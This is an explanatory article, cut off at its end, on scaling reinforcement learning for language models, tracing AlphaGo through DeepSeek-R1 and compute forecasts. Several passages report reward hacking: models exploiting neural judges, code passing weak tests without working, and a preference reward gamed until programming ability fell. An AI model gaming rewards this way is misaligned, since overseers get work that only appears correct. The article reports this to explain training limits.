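# Can reinforcement learning keep AI progress exponential? Self-improving agents and the debate over scaling RL

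## What reinforcement learning is, and what "exponential" can mean here

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. For a long time, RL's best-known successes were in games. Since late 2024, companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have used RL on a growing scale. Many researchers credit it with much of the progress since then, but they disagree about how long this progress can last. Some expect models to keep improving exponentially by learning from their own attempts. Others argue that RL uses computing power inefficiently, that it mostly draws out abilities a model already had, or that developers will run short of good training tasks.

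### From predicting text to attempting tasks

The first and usually largest stage in making a language model is pretraining. The developer feeds in existing text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to figures quoted by the research group Epoch AI. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but pretraining did not reward it for getting a problem right.

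A developer who wants a model to solve problems can collect worked solutions from people and train the model to reproduce them. This kind of training, called imitation, pushes the model back toward the human solution whenever it departs from it, even if the departure was a better route to the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model that DeepSeek trained with RL, argues that copying human reasoning caps a model at the level of the examples and keeps it from finding routes that people would not take. "Caps" probably overstates it, since a model that has imitated thousands of people may combine skills that no one person had together, but the examples still define what counts as success.

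With RL, the developer supplies a problem and a way to check the answer, and the model writes its own solution. Only the outcome affects the score, so a method that no person has written down earns the same reward as the textbook one. The scoring rule doesn't limit the model to human level, and the program AlphaZero far surpassed human players at board games by playing against itself. But RL can only strengthen attempts that the model produces, so it has to start from what the model can do after pretraining.

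Training then depends on how well attempts are checked. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs code against a set of tests. This program is called a verifier, and one complete attempt is a rollout. The task, the setting in which the model works on it and the scoring rule together make up an environment. DeepSeek chose fixed rules of this kind for its reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit neural networks that acted as judges. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and it can still happen with fixed rules, because code can pass a weak set of tests without doing what it was meant to do.

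Plenty of valuable work has no such check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. Success is easier to check in mathematics and coding, and RL has driven gains in both.

### One update, with numbers

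Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for updating a model based on the scores its attempts receive. Older methods usually trained a second network, called a critic and typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO drops the critic and instead compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

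Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. For right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation, which measures how much the eight results disagree, is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.43. GRPO then gives every attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

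A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. The eight values add up to zero. The training software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the two correct attempts become more likely and those in the six wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these values. Two other terms in the formula limit how far the model can drift. The updated model then attempts other problems, and the cycle repeats. In practice, each cycle uses many problems at once.

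Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the update makes the mistake more likely too. It takes many attempts for the updates to favor the useful steps over the rest.

The numbers change with the mix of successes and failures. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) lists the advantages for mixed groups of eight. Some of those advantages appear here, with the means and standard deviations added.

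| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no correct attempts | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no wrong attempts |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a more general result. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the factor that scales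 the update from a problem, and it peaks when half the attempts succeed.

This happens often. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about two-thirds of the time. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all successes or all failures. A developer can keep sampling until both a success and a failure turn up, but the number of attempts needed rises quickly as problems get harder. A formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an average of about 10 attempts when the success rate is one in ten, and about 1,000 when it is one in a thousand. RL therefore needs a supply of tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and that limit moves as the model improves.

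### Two measures of progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It defined a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR timed professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ran AI models on the same set. For each model, it fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

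A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. On tasks it completes, the model is usually several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that collects its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved roughly a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

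The tasks in this measure come with clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a company or its code, and have success criteria that a program can score. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that anything a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment. The measure therefore samples the kind of work that RL trains, and will tend to overstate the models' general ability. The same author reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Real jobs may show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long as those in data on work inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate.

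Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked those timings in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a reliable doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that difficulty rises steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

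The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its points have no natural unit, and the index reflects only what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI is confident that the index tracks a single underlying factor but concedes that the factor is hard to interpret. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures what a model cost to train.

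The same progress can also look different on the two scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart, and in Epoch AI's data their time horizons are about 19 and 137 minutes, a sevenfold difference. If every 20-point gain multiplied the time horizon by seven, models that gained the same number of points each year would follow a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on METR's chart.

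### Three claims in one word

"Exponential" often means that some measure doubles at a steady pace over time. METR's finding that the time horizon doubles every seven months is an example, but it doesn't measure how much compute each doubling took. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the growth in RL compute between OpenAI's models o1 and o3 at more than tenfold. The models came out four months apart, and in Epoch AI's data the time horizon rose from about 39 minutes to about 91. A chart of time horizon by date would show that rise but not the growth in compute. The comparison is rough, because RL was only part of the training and other things changed as well.

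"Exponential" can also describe the compute that progress requires, when each further gain takes a constant multiple of the compute used so far. If every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points on a benchmark, going from 40 to 70 takes a thousand times the compute, and the last ten points require far more than the first ten. Khatri and colleagues found a related pattern in RL, with the success rate following an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. In the middle of the curve, each multiplication of compute produces a similar gain, and later the gains shrink as the success rate approaches a ceiling.

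The time horizon can double at a steady rate even if each doubling takes several times more compute than the last. Suppose the horizon doubles whenever compute quadruples, and developers quadruple their compute every seven months. The horizon will then double every seven months. If budgets tighten and the next quadrupling takes two years, the next doubling will also take two years, even though the training method works exactly as before.

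The most ambitious claim is that AI speeds up its own improvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the rate of progress rises in proportion to the capability already reached, capability grows exponentially even with a fixed stock of computers. Stronger feedback would make it grow faster than exponentially. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages. Higher capability supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn raises capability. A weak stage can stop the acceleration, for instance if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. Davidson distinguishes this loop from a one-time speed-up, in which automating AI research could make progress two or three times faster but then leave it at that pace.

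Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. A long record of steady doubling does not show that AI is improving itself, because growing budgets would produce the same curve. Proof that each gain costs ten times as much as the last would be a reason to doubt that the doubling can continue once budgets stop growing, but it would not change the past record. An acceleration also has several possible causes. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with RL to write out a long chain of thought before answering. A better training method can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Davidson attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, with RL as the example.

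*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration, with separate conditions for pace and cause. Progress must run at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. A company that doubled its pace by buying more chips would meet only the first condition.

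## 2016 to 2022: self-play in board games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. The first player has 361 possible opening moves and a game can last 300 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Over the next three years DeepMind built successors that learned without human games, then mastered chess too, and then planned ahead without being told the rules. Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on all of these successors, later forecast continued exponential progress for language models.

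### AlphaGo and Move 37

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with RL in games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the 2016 paper on the first version, reports a 99.8% win rate against other Go programs and a 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui.

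In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's Move 37 put a stone on the fifth row from the edge. The placement was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *move 37*. In a statement quoted by History of Information, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game.

The move became a standard example of a machine finding something that people had missed. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value in self-play. But AlphaGo had started from human games, so the move is evidence that a program can begin with imitation and then go beyond it. Lee also won the fourth game with a move that DeepMind gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

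### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The network's parameters start out random, so its first games are too.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the averages for all the moves that led there. At every fork, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

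score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has a probability of 0.50, 80 visits and an average value of 0.20. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.18. If c is 1, A scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 and B scores 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28, so the next simulation tries B. If B turns out badly, its average drops and the search goes back to A, but if B keeps doing well, it gets more visits.

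The share of visits that each move ends up with becomes a new set of probabilities, usually much better than the network's own. The program picks its move from these and repeats the process until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the search's probabilities and the eventual winner. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes the network toward 50%. The quantity that training reduces is:

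loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's estimate of z. The sum runs over all moves, where π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. The loss is high when the network predicts the wrong winner or its move probabilities are far from the search's.

The improved network then guides the search in the next games. Because the search starts from better guesses, the same 1,600 simulations find better moves, which make better training targets. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. The best version generated self-play games in batches of 25,000.

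AlphaGo Zero's search corrects each move separately, even in a lost game, whereas GRPO treats every token in an attempt alike. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, explains why this matters with an example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. If two equal players play 100 games, and one wins 51 because of a single better move in one game, training that player to repeat everything it did in its wins would reinforce thousands of ordinary moves along with the one that mattered.

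### From Go to chess, shogi and Atari

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Because the two shared a design, this is good evidence that copying people had limited the program's strength.

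A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals, was rated 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. Master was first trained on human games, but it also used handcrafted features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower than with search and slightly below the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

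AlphaZero applied the loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed features that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and replaced the 55% test with continuous updates to one network. They trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy then played a 100-game match against a strong program.

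| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins / draws / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 / 72 / 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 / 2 / 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 / 0 / 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games. The full nine hours of chess training would have taken one chip more than five years. In play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to pick the ones worth examining. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

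AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out the board position after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which used a trained network for this step instead. The network turned the board or screen into an internal state and predicted how that state would change with each move. The internal state only had to support good predictions of rewards, promising moves and the final result, so it did not need to reproduce the board.

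MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale that puts a human tester at 100%. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari.

MuZero could plan without being given the rules, but it still learned from real games that returned true scores. Its Atari training took 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second.

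### Why the loop kept working

A board game has exact rules, so a program can look many moves ahead and compute each position correctly. Playing a game takes only computing time, so programs could play tens of millions of them. Each game also has a clear result. DeepMind trained its Go programs with a scoring system that a computer can apply to any final position, whereas human players usually stop when they agree on who owns which territory.

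Self-play also gives a program an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. A program that plays itself always faces an equal, and its opponent gets stronger as it improves. This works from the start, because even a game between two random players has a winner. In RL on a fixed set of problems, the difficulty doesn't adjust to the program's ability.

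The loop also requires search to find better moves than the network would choose alone. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this usually holds but is not guaranteed. If the network misjudges final positions, those errors spread back through the search and can make the resulting moves worse than the network's first guess. This can happen if programs always resign early, because the training data then contains few finished games. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked clearly lost, but it played 10% of its games to the end regardless, to check that it rarely resigned games it could have won.

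Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly suited to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side has hidden information, a description that excludes poker. In the blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

### What each gain in strength cost

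A program that learns from its own improving play might improve faster and faster. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied self-play in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated them by playing them against one another.

On every board size, the best rating available for a given amount of compute was flat at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattened again at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board took about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

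The rating therefore rises at a steady pace only if compute keeps multiplying. Self-play makes the player stronger, but it does not reduce the compute needed for the next gain.

This growth looks different when measured in odds of winning, because Elo is logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 500-point gain multiplies the odds by about 18. Measured this way, strength grows slightly faster than compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same point about the shape of the curve and cites earlier experiments that found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. On either scale, the gains depend on multiplying compute.

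Jones also found that with each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could do about one-fifteenth as much search during play and remain equally strong, until it was searching only a single position. For example, a player that needed to examine 150 positions per move would need to examine only 10 after ten times as much training. Whether extra training or extra search is cheaper depends on how much the player is used, because a developer pays for training once but for search at every move. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, credits Jones with anticipating inference scaling, the practice of letting a finished language model use more compute on each task.

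These were small experiments. All the training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, and perfect play was achievable on every board. Jones cautioned that such smooth progress might be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

The training method can also become more efficient, but in Go people made those improvements. Jang credits KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, with cutting the compute needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang's own final training run cost about $3,000, partly because it trained against KataGo, an opponent that DeepMind's researchers didn't have.

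### Why the recipe did not carry over to language

DeepSeek tried a similar loop while developing R1. Its researchers split answers into smaller parts and used a pre-trained value model to guide a tree search through them. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that search could improve a finished model's answers, but that repeating the cycle did not keep improving the model.

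One difficulty is the number of possible continuations. A game of Go has about 130,000 possible sequences after two moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion after two tokens, and its answers can be thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in its account of the project that such a limit can leave the model stuck on an answer that is better only than similar answers.

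To explain the failure, Jang points to the scoring formula, which depends on counting how often the search has tried each move. In Go, the search returns to a promising move hundreds of times. A language model almost never samples the same passage twice, because it can word one idea in countless ways, so the counts are little help in choosing which line of thought to explore further. Jang also suspects that the formula would favor steps that are obviously correct but don't lead to a solution. The size of the search space alone can't explain the failure, since Go is also far too large to search completely, and the network's probabilities make the search manageable by ruling out most moves.

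Partial answers are also harder to judge than unfinished games. AlphaGo Zero learned to evaluate positions from millions of completed games, and its search relied on those evaluations at every step. DeepSeek found it difficult to train a value model that could reliably judge partial answers. Without one, its search could not supply the steadily improving training targets that had driven progress in Go.

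*DeepSearch* (2025) brought tree search back into RL for language models by treating a chunk of 256 tokens, rather than a single token, as one move. This limits the tree to about 64 steps. With longer chunks, the search was less likely to find correct solutions. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the question of tree search for language models remains open. Jang thinks this kind of search suits mathematics, where one can back up and try another path, better than it suits a business negotiation.

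Starting from nothing is also much harder in language. Every game between two random Go players produces a winner, but a language model with random parameters produces gibberish. In Patel's example, a model completing "The sky is" by guessing from 100,000 tokens would need about 100,000 attempts to produce "blue". Developers therefore begin RL with a model that has already learned from human text. In this respect, today's language models are more like the AlphaGo of 2016, which imitated people before it practised on its own, than like AlphaGo Zero.

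They also lack a built-in opponent. A mathematics problem does not get harder when the model improves, so someone has to keep supplying harder ones unless models can learn to set useful tasks for themselves.

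## September 2024 to July 2025: reinforcement learning reaches language models

A language model can learn from its own attempts without an opponent or a search tree if someone has collected problems with known answers. Researchers at Stanford and Google tried this on a small scale in 2022. OpenAI brought RL on reasoning to a leading commercial model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a working method four months later. By July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed to spend as much compute on RL as on pretraining.

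### STaR: training on correct attempts

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and had it reason the same way through thousands of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They threw away every attempt that ended in a wrong answer and trained the model on the rest. The improved model then went through all the questions again. Each round of training restarted from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, so only the solutions carried over from one round to the next.

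When trained to answer with reasoning, GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, the test its training questions came from. A model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. When trained to answer without reasoning, GPT-J scored 60.0%.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that this filter approximates a standard RL update with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so failed attempts contribute nothing to the update. GRPO goes further by also making the wrong attempts less likely.

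Their loop would stall once the model failed to solve any new problems, because it then had nothing new to learn from. To get past this, the researchers revealed the correct answer to a failed problem, asked the model for reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning as if it had never seen the hint. In a separate experiment on adding numbers of up to five digits, 16 rounds brought accuracy to 89.5%. A version trained only on sums and their answers reached 76.3%.

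The filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning that ends in a lucky guess also goes into the training data. On a question with five options, a guess is right one time in five. The approach became much more powerful with larger models and harder problems whose answers are difficult to guess.

### o1 and its two charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The headline results came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

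Two charts in the announcement drew more attention from researchers than the scores. Both plotted AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. One showed the compute used for RL, and the other showed the compute used for thinking during the exam. Accuracy climbed steadily in both, so each further gain of about the same size required multiplying the compute.

A developer could therefore raise accuracy in two ways, much as Jones had found with training and search in Hex. In *How well does RL scale*, the philosopher Toby Ord later used the relation between these two curves to argue that RL improves models little for the compute it uses.

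Another way to use more compute after training was to generate many answers and select one. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, o1's AIME score rose to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%. OpenAI also gave the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics to a version of o1 with extra programming training. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000. The second result is less impressive than it looks because the contest's grader, rather than the model, identified the correct programs.

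Human raters who compared answers to open-ended requests preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but they did not prefer it for some writing tasks.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new kind of training rather than to much more training compute. But OpenAI did not disclose how much compute the RL stage took, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, so outsiders could see that the method worked but couldn't tell what it was.

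### R1-Zero: no reasoning examples

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Around the same time, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi 1.5, another model trained with large-scale RL, according to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. *DeepSeek-R1* gave outsiders their most detailed account up to then of how to build a reasoning model, and it began with an experiment called R1-Zero.

Developers normally train a base model on examples of good answers before they start RL. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied GRPO directly to the base version of V3. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, checked by fixed rules, and to correct use of the markers. Neither part scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the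 training problems because it had no reliable way to check them.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. On MATH, a widely used set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest grades soon levelled off at 90% to 95%. Accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

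The answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length. This is probably because attempts with room for checking and a second approach were correct more often, so the updates favored them. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its work, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation.

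DeepSeek presents this as behaviour that the model developed without instruction, which seems mostly fair, but the researchers also influenced the length of its answers. At step 8,200 they doubled the limit on an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The word "wait", almost absent early in training, became frequent only after about step 8,000, close enough to the change that the two may be connected.

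R1-Zero was built on V3, whose pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web data also included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The description "no reasoning examples" therefore applies only to the RL stage. Researchers soon disputed whether RL had given the model new abilities or drawn out ones it already had.

### Turning R1-Zero into R1

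R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek produced a few thousand readable solutions. It sampled chains of thought from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers, had V3 rewrite them in a conversational style and had people check the results. It then trained the V3 base model on them. In the second stage, DeepSeek resumed RL on reasoning problems, adding a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the output easier to read.

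The third stage resembles STaR on a much larger scale. DeepSeek had the model from the second stage attempt many problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general work. It then went back to the V3 base model and trained it on the whole collection. The last stage was another round of RL, on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary requests.

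| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the first examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. Training on the first set of examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, and RL then restored most of those points. The later stages mainly made the model pleasant and practical to use. On the AIME, R1 finally matched o1, which DeepSeek lists at 79.2%.

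Ordinary requests had no answer key, so DeepSeek trained a separate model to predict which response people would prefer and used its score as the reward. When training on this reward went on too long, the score kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests, an example of reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

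DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because checking a change to a real program can take a long time, which slows down every training cycle. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, against 42.0% for V3. This was a much smaller gain than on AIME, where R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. It also trained six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on R1's 800,000 examples. These models learned to reason well by imitating the examples, without an RL stage, so a developer could avoid most of the expense of RL by training on the output of another developer's model.

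### How long could tenfold growth last?

OpenAI followed o1 with o3 in April 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported increasing RL training compute by "an additional order of magnitude", with clear gains in performance. It also used RL to teach o3 when to search the web, run code or examine an image while working on a problem.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examined how long RL compute could keep growing tenfold between models released four months apart. Total compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute could grow faster than that only while it was a small part of the total, by taking a larger share of each budget. Once RL used about as much compute as the largest training runs, it could grow no faster than they did.

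Epoch AI had little data for estimating how much further RL could scale. OpenAI had published a chart of AIME accuracy against compute for o1 and o3, but hadn't explained what the horizontal axis measured. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. Epoch AI reasoned that a model with so little total training could hardly do competition mathematics, so the axis must measure RL compute alone. For an absolute figure, it used its researcher Ege Erdil's estimate that the RL for R1 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, compared with more than 10²⁶ for the largest training runs.

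By those numbers, RL compute was about 170 times smaller than the frontier's. If it grew tenfold every four months, it would grow a thousandfold in a year while the frontier grew fourfold, shrinking the gap by a factor of 250 a year. A 170-fold gap would close in about 11 months, and a thousandfold gap in 15. Epoch AI likewise concluded that RL might catch up within a year or so, after which a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

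If RL starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL spending raises the total cost of training by 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and a third multiplies it by 5.5. A developer can fit the first two into a normal budget, but the third requires a much larger cluster, much more time or a smaller pretraining run.

Epoch AI saw other possible constraints besides compute. Suitable problems might run out, and nobody knew how well training on mathematics and code would carry over to less clearly defined work. The experiments needed to find a good recipe might also cost far more than the final run. But much of the early progress could have come from better data and methods, in which case it might continue after compute growth slowed. Epoch AI expected o3's successors to be better, partly because people inside the companies, who knew what was coming, sounded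 confident.

### Grok 4 reaches parity

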